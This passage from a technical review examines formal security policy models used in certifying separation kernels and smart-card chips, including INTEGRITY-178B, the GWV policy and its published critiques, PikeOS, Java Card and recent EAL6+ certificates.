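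The second full evaluation ended with a certificate on 31 January 2011. In a vendor announcement in New Electronics, Green Hills called it the second time that NIAP and the NSA had evaluated the kernel, which fits NIAP's count better than Green Hills' own earlier one. SAIC again used the 2007 profile, which the NSA later withdrew. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) describes the method almost word for word as in 2008 and repeats that the product technically satisfies no assurance level.

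The 2011 report has two new warnings. One concerns the L2 cache, which is fast memory inside the processor. Green Hills had switched it off in the evaluated configuration, partly because programs that share a cache can signal to each other by slowing each other down. NIAP expected that customers might switch it on to gain speed, and warned that this could have serious implications for security. SAIC had not evaluated the kernel with the cache on, so the certificate does not cover that configuration.

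The other warning contradicts the first report. In 2008, NIAP stated that the kernel's circuit board drew power from a shared connection, the PCI bus, but otherwise had no security dependency on the bus or the devices attached to it. In 2011, NIAP stated that "it may be necessary to trust some of the other devices on the bus". It attributed this to the PCI hardware without elaborating. Devices on such a bus can often read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's memory protection.

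Both reports list the same part numbers for the board and the processor, so the dependency probably existed in 2008 too. If so, the laboratory, the validators and the NSA's testers either all missed it the first time or knew of it and left it out of the public report. The proof could not have revealed it, because the model does not include the bus.

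## What did outside researchers find when they examined the published separation policy?

SAIC's reasons for accepting the formal model of INTEGRITY-178B are confidential, but Greve and colleagues published the 2003 policy behind the model in full, with an example of a system that relies on it. Researchers outside the evaluation could therefore test both the policy and the example. They found that some insecure systems satisfy the policy and that the paper had left out some assumptions, but they also made mistakes themselves.

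### The firewall example

The team at Rockwell Collins changed the policy many times because they could not prove anything with the early versions, as Greve, Richards and Wilding (2004) recall in *Formal Verification of AAMP7 Intrinsic Partitioning*. The team decided that only an interesting application would show whether the policy was any good, and chose a firewall. The proof about the firewall led them to the published formula.

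In the example, partition F is the firewall and handles sensitive data, which partition B must never receive. F removes the sensitive parts and puts the rest in outbox, a memory segment that belongs to B. A segment is "black" if it contains nothing sensitive. Greve and colleagues do not define what counts as sensitive. They only assume that blackness behaves in certain ways, mainly these:

- If every segment in the machine is black, every segment is still black one step later.
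- Whether a segment is black depends only on its contents.
- A function called scrub can make any segment black without changing the other segments or which partition is running.

To show that this is reasonable, they imagine a computer that attaches an extra bit to all data to mark whether it is black. The result of an operation is black only if all its inputs are.

Two more assumptions describe the firewall. The first is that F never turns a black outbox into one that is not black. The second is that, of the segments in other partitions, only F's may influence B, and the only segment of B they may influence is outbox.

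From all this and the GWV policy, ACL2 proved that if B's segments are all black at the start, they are still black after any number of steps. Suppose B is running and its segments are black. The proof compares the real machine with an imaginary one in which every segment outside B has been scrubbed. Every segment in the imaginary machine is then black, so all of them are still black one step later. While B is running, the policy lets B's segments depend only on B's own memory, which scrubbing did not touch. The step therefore has the same effect on B in both machines, and B's segments stay black in the real one too.

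Contradictory assumptions would have made this proof worthless. ACL2 normally guards against them but could not here, because the firewall assumptions added conditions to functions the team had already introduced. The team therefore wrote a concrete definition for every function and had ACL2 prove that the definitions meet all the assumptions. This check runs automatically whenever someone rebuilds the proof.

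### Asking the authors what they meant

Alves-Foss and Taylor published a critique of the policy, *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy*, in November 2004, five months before Green Hills announced the evaluation of its kernel. They wanted to prevent people from misapplying a policy that was about to be used for certification. They worked at the University of Idaho and were outside the evaluation, but they were not entirely independent of its sponsors, because the Department of Defense and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, paid for part of their work.

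The outside researchers had trouble working out what the formula described, so they asked the 2003 paper's authors. A running program has a program counter, registers and a stack, and the paper mentions none of them. In the paper, next(s) is the state after a single step, but a step could be one instruction or a million.

The authors explained that the policy applies at "cut points", when the kernel has saved the previous partition's registers to protected memory but has not yet loaded the next partition's. In one step, the kernel then loads the current partition, runs it until an event interrupts it, saves its registers and clears the processor. A step usually contains many instructions.

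This answer exposed a gap. A program could write a secret to memory that an external device can read, then overwrite it with harmless data before the step ends. The memory would contain what it should at the next cut point, so the system would satisfy the policy even though the device may already have read the secret. Alves-Foss and Taylor call this a classic attack. They state the assumption the policy needs, which is that nothing visible from outside between cut points matters for security, but they do not repair the policy.

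The answer also established that a partition's state includes its saved registers. These must be in a memory segment, and dia, the list of permitted influences, must normally let only the partition's own segments influence that segment. A developer who had read only the 2003 paper could leave the registers out of the model and still prove the theorem. DCSSI's requirement for a written explanation of a model's concepts is meant to address this sort of problem.

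### An untrusted program that may write to the outbox

Alves-Foss and Taylor then built an insecure system that satisfies the policy. They added a partition called "untrusted" to the firewall example. This partition is supposed to read the firewall's data in seg1 and keep an audit record in seg2.

| Segment | Belongs to | Segments that may influence it |
|---|---|---|
| seg1 (sensitive data) | firewall, untrusted | none |
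| seg2 (audit record) | untrusted | seg1 |
| outbox | b | seg1 |

While untrusted is running, the policy says that the next value of outbox may depend on its present value and on D, the segments that may influence outbox and belong to the running partition. Only seg1 may influence outbox, and seg1 belongs to untrusted, so D contains seg1.

Suppose that `seg1` contains the sensitive number 7 and the program `untrusted` copies it straight into `outbox`. Any two states that agree on `seg1` and `outbox` give the same result, so a kernel that allows the copy satisfies the policy, even though the number reaches `b` without passing through the firewall. The policy restricts where information comes from but not which program moves it.

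The problem arises only if the modeller leaves out part of the partition's state. If untrusted has another segment for its program code, and that segment is not allowed to influence outbox, the kernel violates the policy. A state in which the code copies seg1 and a state in which it does nothing agree on D and on outbox, but outbox becomes 7 in the first and keeps its old value in the second. Alves-Foss and Taylor also suggest the more direct remedy of including the partition's identity in dia.

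The formula they print for this case is wrong. According to the formula, if outbox ends up different in two states with the same partition running, that partition must be the firewall. This is the guarantee that fails, not a proof that it fails. The formula would be false even for a secure kernel, because outbox might already have differed between the two states.

The example is consistent with the 2003 firewall theorem, which assumes that the source segment belongs to the firewall alone. In the example, seg1 also belongs to untrusted, so the theorem does not apply. A reader could easily miss this, because the published paper by Greve and colleagues describes the source segments in English as "both in partition F and not in partition B". The insecure system fits that description, since seg1 is in the firewall and not in b. Only the formula next to the description excludes sharing with a third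 partition. Their draft from March 2003 had described the segments correctly, as "all associated only with partition f". The proof tool could not detect that the published sentence was weaker than the formula.

### A promise that ordinary processors cannot keep

Alves-Foss and Taylor also found that the policy can require more than an ordinary kernel can enforce. Suppose partition P has a secret key and some public data, and only the public data may influence partition Q's inbox. P's program can load the key into a register and then write the register to the inbox. An ordinary kernel controls which memory P can read and write, but it can't follow a value through the registers. That would require hardware that tags every value with its origin.

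They therefore add a rule. If a partition may modify a segment, dia must allow everything that the partition can read to influence that segment. Their formal version, dia-complete, is narrower and covers only a partition's own segments:

If a is in segs(p), then every segment in segs(p) is in dia(a).

Under the broader rule, dia must list P's key as a permitted influence on Q's inbox, so a kernel that lets P copy the key satisfies the policy. The rule stops a developer from claiming a protection that the kernel cannot provide, though it does not make the kernel safer. An architect who reads dia can see the danger and move the key to a partition with no access to the inbox.

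The rule does not help with the untrusted auditor. It can only add permitted influences, so seg1 remains a permitted influence on outbox.

Despite all this, Alves-Foss and Taylor write that they are not suggesting that the policy "needs substantial rewriting or has major flaws". They are blunter in their conference slides, where they describe a policy under which Bob can open a padlock only if he has the key. One can prove a great deal from that policy, but it does not help if the padlock is on a brown paper sack. Their milder verdict is fair for a reader who knows about cut points and saved registers, but too generous for an evaluator who has only the 2003 paper and the proof.

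### Noninterference as a yardstick

Alves-Foss and Taylor compared the GWV policy with noninterference, the kind of policy that Rushby favoured. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had defined noninterference in 1982, but the comparison used a later version by William Bevier and William Young, which consists of two conditions on a single step. Alves-Foss and Taylor concluded that GWV is at least as strong as noninterference. They also found that GWV supports policies in which information may flow from one partition to another only through an intermediary, such as an encryption unit.

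To get this result, Alves-Foss and Taylor had to change Bevier and Young's requirement. The original says that if partition P may not communicate with partition Q, running P must leave Q's memory unchanged. GWV allows Q's memory to change by itself, for example when a counter ticks, so they required only that any change to Q's memory when P runs not depend on what P's memory contains.

The difference can matter when P can influence how often it runs. Suppose Q has a counter that goes up only when P runs. The original condition forbids this, while the changed condition and the GWV policy both allow it. P could then use the counter to send Q a message. With a fixed schedule, the counter would give Q no new information.

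The developers of another small kernel later proved a variant of noninterference directly about its C code, so they did not need such a comparison. Their paper, *seL4*, also states how to configure the kernel so that the proof applies. The strongest restriction is that devices must not access memory directly.

### When consistent assumptions are not enough

In March 2004, eight months before the Idaho analysis, Rushby reproduced the firewall proof in PVS, a proof tool from SRI International. This was a useful check on ACL2, but only for the firewall proof and not for any kernel. Rushby also simplified the assumptions with a function called blacken, which makes every segment black at once instead of scrubbing one at a time, and leaves segments that are already black unchanged.

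Van der Meyden (2010), in *Remarks on the GWV Firewall*, showed that Rushby's assumptions follow from the original ones if the number of segments is finite. In that case, Rushby's theorem covers at least as many systems as the original. Van der Meyden also objected that the assumptions in both versions had only been shown to be consistent. Showing this requires just one system that meets them, but anyone who wants to use the theorem needs to know whether their own system does.

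Both versions of the theorem require a state in which every segment is black, because scrub or blacken has to produce one. Some systems have no such state. For example, an encryption device may always have a secret key in memory. If the model includes only states that contain the key, the theorem does not apply, however well the firewall works. The developer could add imaginary states without the key, but would then have to prove the theorem's other assumptions for those states too. Van der Meyden's own example is a machine with three segments, each containing a 0 or a 1, that are never all 1 at once. If black means 1, the machine has no state in which every segment is black.

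Van der Meyden also noticed that the formula contradicts Greve and colleagues' claim that their policy allows data to arrive from outside while an unrelated partition is running. If no segment of the running partition may influence an inbox, the inbox's next value can depend only on its present value. An empty inbox that receives "yes" on one occasion and "no" on another violates this condition, unless its empty state already encodes which message is coming. A counter satisfies the condition because its present value determines its next value. Alves-Foss and Taylor had repeated the claim without noticing the conflict.

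To remove the restriction on systems, van der Meyden replaced all the assumptions about blackness with a single condition. If the next value of a segment depends only on the running partition and certain other segments, and those segments are all black, then the segment will be black after the step. Van der Meyden proved by hand that this condition is enough for the firewall theorem.

### An error in the correction

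Ruud Koolen and Julien Schmaltz of Eindhoven University of Technology discovered that the proof is wrong when they entered it into Isabelle for the EURO-MILS project. *Formal Methods for MILS* gives a counterexample with two segments and three states that form a cycle. B can read only the outbox segment, while F can read both segments.

| State | Next state | Running | outbox | inbox | Is outbox black? | Is inbox black? |
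|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | F | 1 | 3 | no | no |
| 2 | 3 | F | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| 3 | 1 | B | 2 | 3 | yes | no |

In state 3, B's only segment is black. One step later it is not, so the firewall theorem is false for this machine. Yet the machine satisfies van der Meyden's condition. Predicting the next value of outbox requires knowing inbox, because F is running and outbox contains 1 in both states 1 and 2, but the next value is 1 from state 1 and 2 from state 2. Since inbox is never black, the condition does not require outbox to stay black.

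Van der Meyden's proof considered only states in which B is running, where outbox can be predicted without inbox, but the condition covers all states together. Koolen and Schmaltz repaired the condition by comparing only states in which the same partition is running. With this change, the proof passes Isabelle's checks. The original condition was slightly too weak, but van der Meyden was right that one weaker condition can replace Rushby's assumptions, since the repaired condition still follows from them.

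They also propose a stronger condition that compares the states in any chosen set. This condition and Rushby's assumptions do not imply each other, but either is enough to prove the theorem.

The counterexample does not affect the earlier proofs. Outbox has the same contents in states 1 and 2 but is black in only one of them, which both Greve's team and Rushby had ruled out. Van der Meyden had deliberately dropped that rule so that blackness could depend on where data came from.

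### What applies to GWVr2

The INTEGRITY-178B model uses GWVr2, which describes information flow with a graph and has no partitions. In Hardin, Greve cites the Idaho analysis when explaining that the limits of the 2003 theorem led to GWVr1 and GWVr2. Some of the criticisms no longer apply to the newer theorem.

| Finding | How the reviewers found it | Does it apply to GWVr2? |
|---|---|---|
| A program can break the policy and undo the damage within a step | Asking the authors what a step is | Yes |
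| A model without registers or code can hide a forbidden write | Asking the authors, then building an insecure system that passes | Yes, in a different form |
| dia can promise more than a processor can enforce | Comparing the formula with real hardware | No, because the graph comes from the code |
| A counter can reveal when another partition runs | Comparing the policy with noninterference | Only in part, because the graph must list this influence but need not forbid it |
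| The policy excludes data arriving from outside | Working out what the formula implies | No, because the state includes the inputs |
| The firewall theorem excludes some secure systems | Building a machine that does not meet the assumptions | No, because it concerns a proof from the 2003 policy |

Greve's formal version of GWVr2 requires the list of elements to be complete, meaning that two states that agree on every element are the same state. A developer whose model includes the registers therefore can't leave them off the list, but the list can still be complete if the model itself omits the registers. Someone therefore has to check the model against the processor.

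The gap within a step is harder to close. For INTEGRITY-178B, one step is a whole pass through the scheduling loop, and GWVr2 relates the state at the end of the pass to the state at the start. A model that recorded every output in order could detect a secret that a program sends out and then overwrites, but it would not detect a device reading the secret directly from memory before the program overwrites it. In 2011, NIAP warned that customers might have to trust devices on the PCI bus, which may be able to read memory this way.

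## How did other certified products arrive at their models?

Rockwell Collins adapted the theorem for INTEGRITY-178B from a policy that its engineers had helped write. Other teams found no published policy that fitted their product, or worked with a certifier that had firm ideas about what to prove.

### A chip without an operating system

Lotz, Kessler and Walter wrote a model at Siemens for a chip under evaluation at ITSEC level E4, and described it in *A Formal Security Model for Microprocessor Hardware* (1999). The chip combined a processor and an encryption unit with three kinds of memory. The operating system and applications would be added later, and when Siemens designed the hardware, it knew only that they would run where security mattered.

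*ITSEC* allowed the team to refer to a published model. But models like Bell and LaPadula's describe operations such as reading, writing and granting access rights, and nobody knew whether the future operating system would have them. The team therefore started from the objectives in the security target. The chip had to protect the data and security functions in its memory from unauthorised access or modification, and prevent unauthorised use of its test routines. "Unauthorised" was hard to define because the people who would decide who may do what had not yet written their software.

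In the model, the chip's state consists of its stored functions, its stored data and its current phase of life:

- In phase 0 (construction), only the manufacturer can run functions. A successful test deletes the test functions for this phase and moves the chip to phase 1.
- In phase 1 (upload), the manufacturer can also load the operating system and applications. Another successful test deletes the remaining test functions and moves the chip to phase 2.
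- In phase 2 (operation), anyone can run any function on the chip, but nobody can load new ones.
- A failed test puts the chip in an error state, which it can never leave. It then reveals nothing but its serial number.

If the manufacturer runs a phase 1 test too early, the chip moves to phase 2 without any applications, which makes it useless but not insecure.

The model's inputs include requests to run and load functions, and an input called "spy", which represents physical attacks such as inspecting the silicon with a microscope. Lotz and colleagues did not claim that the chip always withstands these attacks. An attack on a secret object may reveal nothing, or it may destroy the chip. In the worst case, the attacker learns the secret and the chip enters the error state. The corresponding property allows this worst case only once in a chip's life.

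This policy is reasonable if the secrets of one chip are of little use in attacking another. The real chip helps by deriving its keys partly from its own random number, but the model does not describe how the chip makes keys, so a reviewer would have to check this elsewhere.

The team settled the meaning of "unauthorised" by treating every function on the chip in phase 2 as legitimate. If an operating system had a function that gave the chip's master encryption key to anyone who asked, all five of the model's security objectives would still hold, because the secrecy objective covers only spying. Lotz and colleagues accepted this because they could not rule out that such output would be harmless in some application. A chip maker can hardly do better without knowing the application, but whoever builds the application needs to know that the proof leaves it to them to prevent harmful output.

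The proof also relies on three axioms about the software. The third is that no function available in phase 2 ever outputs one of the chip's security functions. One of the objectives is that nobody except the manufacturer can obtain a security function without destroying the chip. For ordinary use in phase 2, this objective only repeats the axiom. Lotz and colleagues explain that the chip's mechanisms already prevent direct access, and that they added the axiom to exclude programs that reveal a security function by a lucky guess or by accident. DCSSI's later rules would have required a justification for the axiom.

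Lotz and colleagues knew McLean's objection to defining security one state at a time, and their objectives cover whole sequences of states, inputs and outputs. For example, the chip may delete a security function only when it changes phase or enters the error state. A description of a single secure state could not express this rule, because the rule is about transitions.

### What the Siemens team learned

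The formal work took about two months, including the time the team spent understanding the design and supporting the evaluation. It was about a tenth of the total evaluation effort.

The team found no general method for deciding which security functions to model in detail, and *ITSEC* left the choice to the modellers. They modelled the phases explicitly because some objectives refer to them. They left encryption out and simply stated that spying reveals nothing useful. A detailed model would have needed keys, random numbers and an account of what the attacker knows. They thought this would only have led to more assumptions, this time about the ciphers.

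The team recommends showing a first version of the model to the product's developers as early as possible, and kept its own model simple so that people without training in formal methods could discuss it. The general concepts caused little trouble. The mistakes were in details such as missing cases, missing parameters and badly handled exceptions. The team considered proofs essential for finding them.

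Lotz and colleagues also report that the model became their main tool for giving a precise meaning to words like "legitimate" and "allowed", which were still in the security target. The modellers therefore decided what the target's policy meant. An evaluator who compared the target with the model would have found no contradiction, because the target was too vague for there to be one.

### A Navy device and a certifier with its own plan

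The US Naval Research Laboratory verified a family of encryption devices for the Navy. The first, PEIP I, was already on board submarines when Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues described the work in *Verifying a Separation Kernel for a Cryptographic Device* (2002). For PEIP I, they had turned a requirements document written in ordinary language into a formal specification and checked it against seven security properties. Most of these concerned emergencies, such as the requirement that the device erase its keys if someone tampers with it. They found that the specification violated one of the seven.

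PEIP II had to process data at many security levels on separate channels, so the NSA required an "EAL7-like" evaluation of its separation kernel. The policy is that data must never flow from one channel to another.

The laboratory wanted to work from the top down by describing each channel as its own machine, proving that these machines are separate, and then proving that the real device behaves the same way. The NSA proposed starting from the kernel by specifying what it does, proving that the specification enforces separation, and walking through the code to confirm that it matches. The NSA had to certify the device, and the team adopted its proposal.

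The first approach had already helped the team understand the device, but it missed temporary storage and the need to clear memory when the kernel switches between processes. Both matter in the table that records which process may read or write which storage area. A process that reads channel 1's memory and writes to channel 2's plainly violates the policy. Two processes can also violate it together if one copies data from channel 1 into a temporary buffer and the other copies the buffer into channel 2. Heitmeyer and colleagues concluded that the precise meaning of separation "must be determined in context".

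The group later published a complete verification of a separation kernel in an embedded device that it did not name, perhaps PEIP II. Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues (2008), in *Applying Formal Methods to a Certifiably Secure Software System*, developed the method to support a Common Criteria evaluation. One of them was John McLean, who had devised System Z. The policy now had five parts, which *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) sets out as formulas. In words, they are:

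- **No exfiltration.** An event in a partition changes only that partition's own memory.
- **No infiltration.** If a partition's memory is the same in two states, it is still the same after the same event in both.
- **Temporal separation.** When no partition is processing data, all the partitions' data areas are empty.
- **Separation of control.** A partition's memory does not change while another partition is running.
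- **Kernel integrity.** Processing in a partition does not change the memory area that holds the shared programs and data.

The third property prevents old data from remaining in memory for the next user, which closes the gap the team noticed in 2002. Despite its name, the property does not concern how long anything takes.

According to *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, 2017), the first two properties adapt the GWV policy. The Navy's version is stricter. Its partitions never need to exchange anything, so the policy has no list of permitted influences like GWV's dia, which removes the risk of errors in that list. Separation of control even forbids a counter from advancing in an idle partition, which Greve and colleagues had wanted to allow.

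The kernel has about 3,000 lines of C and assembly code. Its specification takes up 15 pages of ordinary language, or 368 lines in the notation of TAME, a tool that makes the PVS proof system easier to use. The team spent two and a half weeks on the specification and the properties, three and a half on the TAME model and the proof, and five on showing that the code conforms to the specification.

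The work went quickly partly because Heitmeyer and colleagues divided the code into three categories, and only the first, less than 10 percent of the total, needed formal verification. The team left one of the other categories, code that matches no behaviour in the specification, out of the verification. A reviewer must check the classification as carefully as the proof, because the theorem does not cover a function that can reach another partition's memory if someone puts it in the wrong category.

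The 15 pages probably mattered as much as the proof to anyone judging the policy. The laboratory had identified four groups that needed to understand the specification: the hardware and software designers, the future users, the NSA and the verification team. Most of them could read ordinary language but not PVS.

### Java Card: formal objectives as well as a formal policy

The smart card company Gemalto took formal modelling further up the chain of documents. Beckert and colleagues describe its work on a Java Card virtual machine, the program that runs applications on the card. Gemalto's engineers Chetali and Nguyen reported on it in 2008, by which time the product was in use. They wrote four models, each a more detailed version of the one before:

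1. the security objectives
2. the security policy model
3. the functional specification, together with the high-level design
4. the low-level design.

The objectives, normally written in ordinary language, also had a formal version, so the developers could prove that the policy model satisfies them. Someone still has to compare the formal objectives, rather than the policy model, with the ordinary-language ones, but the objectives are shorter than a policy model and closer to what a buyer cares about. The step from the functional specification to the design was trivial, and most of the effort went into proving the link between the functional specification and the policy model.

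The developers applied all the formal methods that EAL7 requires, but the product was certified at EAL4+ because EAL7 also requires a lot of other work that they did not do. Version 3.1 let developers choose the scope of the model, so a card with four linked models can have a lower EAL than a chip with one small model.

Another smart card product, the Mondex electronic purse, reached *ITSEC* level E6, which Beckert and colleagues compare to EAL7. Its developers wrote the specification in Z notation and did the proofs with pen and paper. Mondex later became a popular exercise for researchers, who checked its design with several modern tools. But they did not work from the specification used in the certification, so their findings apply to the certified purse only as far as the two specifications agree.

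A policy choice can become part of the code, as it did in one of these exercises. Schmitt and Tonin rewrote the purse's protocol for Java Card and specified each function formally. One function must report an error and leave the card's state unchanged when the card's log is full. This is one of the permitted choices for a full audit log, and a proof about the code does not show that it was the best one.

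### PikeOS: three attempts at a policy

PikeOS, an operating system from the German company SYSGO, runs applications with different safety and security levels on the same hardware. Researchers and SYSGO engineers tried several ways of stating what its separation kernel guarantees.

Baumann, Bormer and colleagues, two of them from SYSGO, worked directly on the source code and set out to prove that the kernel keeps different applications' memory separate. As *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* explains, this property is easy to state in ordinary language, but they could not define it directly in their verification tool's language. They replaced it with many smaller assertions about what individual memory manager functions do. Although a computer can check each assertion, a person has to judge whether together they amount to separation.

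SYSGO also tried the GWV policy. It did not quite fit PikeOS, where one partition can run different tasks at different times. The new version of the policy therefore compares two states only if the same partition and task are running in both. It also makes the list of permitted influences depend on the running partition. In the notation used earlier, D becomes the intersection of diaStrong(a, current(s)) and segs(current(s)), where diaStrong may list fewer segments than dia.

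The second change is the remedy Alves-Foss and Taylor had suggested for their untrusted auditor, the program that copied the firewall's sensitive data directly into the outbox. With diaStrong, the architect can allow the data to influence the outbox while the firewall is running and forbid it while the auditor is running. Forbidding it makes D empty, so a kernel that permits the auditor's copy violates the policy.

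The EURO-MILS project then wrote a new model. According to its *Formal Specification of a Generic Separation Kernel*, the project could not apply the established theories to PikeOS because they had been written for abstract academic models. The new model has four levels. The first is a simple machine with inputs and outputs, and the second adds separation and the security policy. At the third level, a kernel call no longer happens all at once, so an interrupt can arrive in the middle. The fourth lets the kernel abort or delay an action.

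The third level matters most for judging the policy. Alves-Foss and Taylor showed that a step in the 2003 GWV policy is long enough for a program to misbehave and then erase the evidence. A model with interruptible calls divides the kernel's work into smaller steps, which gives a program less opportunity to do this.

EURO-MILS then used the model to specify the PikeOS interface in the proof tool Isabelle, to support certification up to EAL7. The specification includes memory, files, events and messages between partitions. The same project also proposed the evaluation method that puts every policy on the evaluator's list by default, so its partners suggested both a model for this kind of product and the rules for judging it. The rules were strict, though, and Bergé and colleagues added a catalogue of attacks for evaluators to try. One uses a DMA controller, which moves data without the processor's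 help, to reach protected memory. The published proof for seL4 excludes such devices, so an evaluator who tries this attack tests something a kernel proof can easily leave out.

### What developers model, and what they leave out

| Product | Evaluation | Notation or proof tool | Where the policy came from | What the team modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens processor, 1999 | *ITSEC* E4 | State machine, proofs by induction | The security target, as the modellers understood it | Secrecy and integrity of stored functions and data; use of test functions |
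| AAMP7G processor, from 2004 | EAL7 criteria | ACL2 | The GWV policy | Separation of partitions |
| Navy device, 2006 to 2008 | Common Criteria | TAME and PVS | A ban on flows between partitions, partly in the form of GWV | Five separation properties |
| INTEGRITY-178B, 2008 | High Robustness | ACL2 | GWVr2, a generalisation of GWV | All flows of information in one step |
| Java Card virtual machine, 2008 | EAL4+ | Abstract state machines | The product's security objectives | Objectives, policy, interfaces and design |
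| PikeOS, 2011 to 2015 | Aimed at up to EAL7 | Isabelle | An extended GWV policy, then a new model | Separation and information flow |

Four of the six products used some form of GWV. Zhao found more broadly that companies seeking a certificate tend to choose GWV, while university researchers prefer noninterference. GWV drew on the Mathematically Analyzed Separation Kernel, which the US Department of Defense started in 1997 and Motorola used on its smart cards. An evaluator can therefore compare a new kernel's policy with several earlier ones, but the comparison will not reveal a weakness that they all inherited. The changes for PikeOS show that developers can correct a weakness once they know about it.

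The policies in the table mostly govern who can read or change memory. This suits proof tools, because a modeller can describe memory as a list of values and compare them before and after a step. Such a policy also applies to almost any product, so the modeller does not need to know what the data mean or what the applications are for.

Formal models of separation kernels usually leave out time. Zhao found few attempts to prove that a kernel gives each partition its share of processor time, both because the Common Criteria call for a model of separation in space when a laboratory evaluates a separation kernel and because time is hard to express in the logic of most proof tools. Honeywell did verify the time sharing of its aircraft kernel DEOS. It first used a tool that tries every possible behaviour, but switched to PVS because the tool could handle only one configuration at a time. Nobody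 has properly studied how separation in space and separation in time affect each other, although partitions that share a resource can influence the schedule. For example, a model of memory alone cannot show the jitter in INTEGRITY-178B.

Information can also leak through an interface taken from an industry standard. ARINC 653 defines the services that a kernel in an aircraft offers to applications. Researchers formally specified its communication services and tried to prove that they leak no information. They found covert channels in the standard and in two open-source kernels that follow it. A developer who had modelled only memory access for such a kernel could have completed the security proof without noticing these channels.

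The Siemens model, at least, also omits the strength of encryption and the behaviour of the applications. It includes physical attacks because they are the main threat to a chip. Models of separation kernels generally assume that the hardware works and that nobody tampers with it.

### Recent certificates for smart cards and chips

According to Beckert and colleagues, only three hardware devices and no software products had reached EAL6 or higher by March 2010, out of more than a thousand certified products. Their count evidently excludes INTEGRITY-178B, whose claim to EAL6+ was disputed. Certificates at EAL6 or higher are no longer so rare. Thales, which bought Gemalto in 2019, received at least two in 2025 from ANSSI, the French certification body that succeeded DCSSI.

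| Certificate | Developer | Level | Added requirement for fixing flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI-CC-2025/30 | Thales | EAL6+ | ALC_FLR.1 |
| ANSSI-CC-2025/39 | Idemia | EAL6+ | ALC_FLR.3 |
| ANSSI-CC-2025/57 | Thales | EAL6+ | ALC_FLR.2 |
| BSI-DSZ-CC-1206-V4-2025 | Infineon | EAL6+ | ALC_FLR.1 |

*Comparing certificates*, from sec-certs, lists ADV_SPM.1, the requirement for a formal model, for the first Thales product and the Idemia product. Sec-certs also lists it for the second Thales product and the Infineon product. None of these lists names the policies that were modelled. The main visible difference between the four is how the developer must deal with flaws reported after certification, which has nothing to do with the model.

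The "V4" in Infineon's certificate number marks the fourth version of a certification. A developer that certifies the same product line again has good reason to keep its existing model, so the model may be several years older than the certificate. Lotz and colleagues hoped for this kind of reuse, expecting their model to serve as a basis for many other processor products. Reuse saves money and gives reviewers more time to find mistakes, provided each new evaluator reads the model afresh.

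The public documents give some idea of the functions involved. The *Security Target Lite* (2025) for one chip has sections on memory access control and on a policy for the flash loader, which writes new code or data into the chip's memory. These are the two functions for which Europe's temporary exception requires a formal model. Another chip's *Public Security Target* (2025) has "EAL5 and EAL6 augmented" on its cover under CC:2022. Two levels for one product are consistent with evaluating some parts more deeply than the rest.

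In 2026 the industry got a permanent version of this arrangement. *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), from the digital security trade association Eurosmart, presents a new protection profile for security chips and a set of accompanying modules. The profile has optional packages for secure loading of data, cryptographic services, access control based on memory addresses, and authentication of the chip to outside parties. The modules require a higher level of assurance, including the formal model, for some of the profile's functions, at least authentication and secure loading.

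The minimum for chips under the temporary exception did not include authentication, so a developer that uses this module has to model more than before. Because the profile is public and applies to competitors as well, the choice of functions no longer depends on a single developer. But the developer still writes the formulas. If a module requires a proof that loading is secure, someone at the chip company has to decide what "secure" means for each step of loading, just as the Siemens team had to decide what "legitimate" meant.

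## Is there evidence that these models made products more secure, and what did they cost?

No controlled study has compared similar products developed with and without a formal security policy model. The evidence consists of teams' reports on their own work, experts' arguments, and flaws that outsiders found in products after certification.

### What modelling has uncovered

Several teams found mistakes by writing a model or trying to prove something about it. These mistakes included a violated security property in the specification of a Navy encryption device, missing cases in the Siemens chip model, and covert channels in the ARINC 653 aircraft standard. Ordinary tests can easily miss such mistakes because testers usually check a product against its specification.

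None of these teams reported how many of the mistakes a careful design review without mathematics would have caught. Teams also have more reason to publish a success than to report that a model revealed no mistakes.

Results were more mixed for Caernarvon, a smart card operating system that IBM began in 1998 and designed for EAL7. Caernarvon had a formally specified security policy, but the team found about a dozen bugs in its file system with a static analysis tool, which examines source code without running it. *Tooling in Support of Common Criteria Evaluation* (Toll, Weber and colleagues, 2007) reports that some variables could be read before the program had set them, and some calculations went wrong when they mixed long and short numbers. The file system had only about 5,000 statements and had already been tested extensively.

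A policy model leaves out details like these, so it could not have revealed the bugs. The team also tried deriving tests from a model of the file system, with disappointing results. Much of what the real code did was manage flash memory, which the model did not describe.

Caernarvon never went on sale, but IBM used its security policy as the basis for the policies of a Linux system and a large data-processing system.

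### Resistance to skilled attackers

Toll, Karger and colleagues write that systems evaluated at EAL6, EAL7 or the equivalent older levels are the only ones "shown to be generally resistant against sophisticated penetration attacks". Typical commercial operating systems had reached only EAL4.

They give no data for this claim, and it is partly circular. A laboratory attacks the product during the evaluation, and a product that fails does not get a certificate. Every certified product has therefore withstood the laboratory's attacks, but later attackers may have more time or better ideas.

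Even if products certified at the highest levels do resist attack, the formal model may not be the reason. Those levels also require a simple design, exhaustive tests and a search for covert channels, and any of these could explain the resistance. A developer can also add AVA_VAN.5, the vulnerability analysis that EAL6 and EAL7 require, to an evaluation at a lower level. For example, sec-certs lists a product from the company RISE at EAL3 with AVA_VAN.5.

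Anderson (2008), a critic of the Common Criteria, makes a better argument for high assurance in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of a security textbook. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but that is 1 percent of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug.

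Anderson concludes that an army cannot rely only on a large commercial product, and also needs something that enforces access rules and is simple enough to verify. He warns in the same chapter that "often the wrong thing gets proved", so his conclusion supports small kernels with a proof only if the proof is about the right property.

### The gap between model and code

Beckert, Bruns and Grebing object that a proof about a model does not show that the code is secure. They cite DeLong and Rushby, who found that the gap between the specification documents and the product widens as the assurance level rises. More of the evidence added at high levels concerns abstract descriptions.

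Tests do not close this gap, because no evaluation level requires the developer to derive them from the model. A developer could have a correct proof about memory protection and thousands of successful tests without ever testing the case on which the proof depends. Beckert and colleagues would like certifiers to use proofs about the source code, which they think could even replace functional testing.

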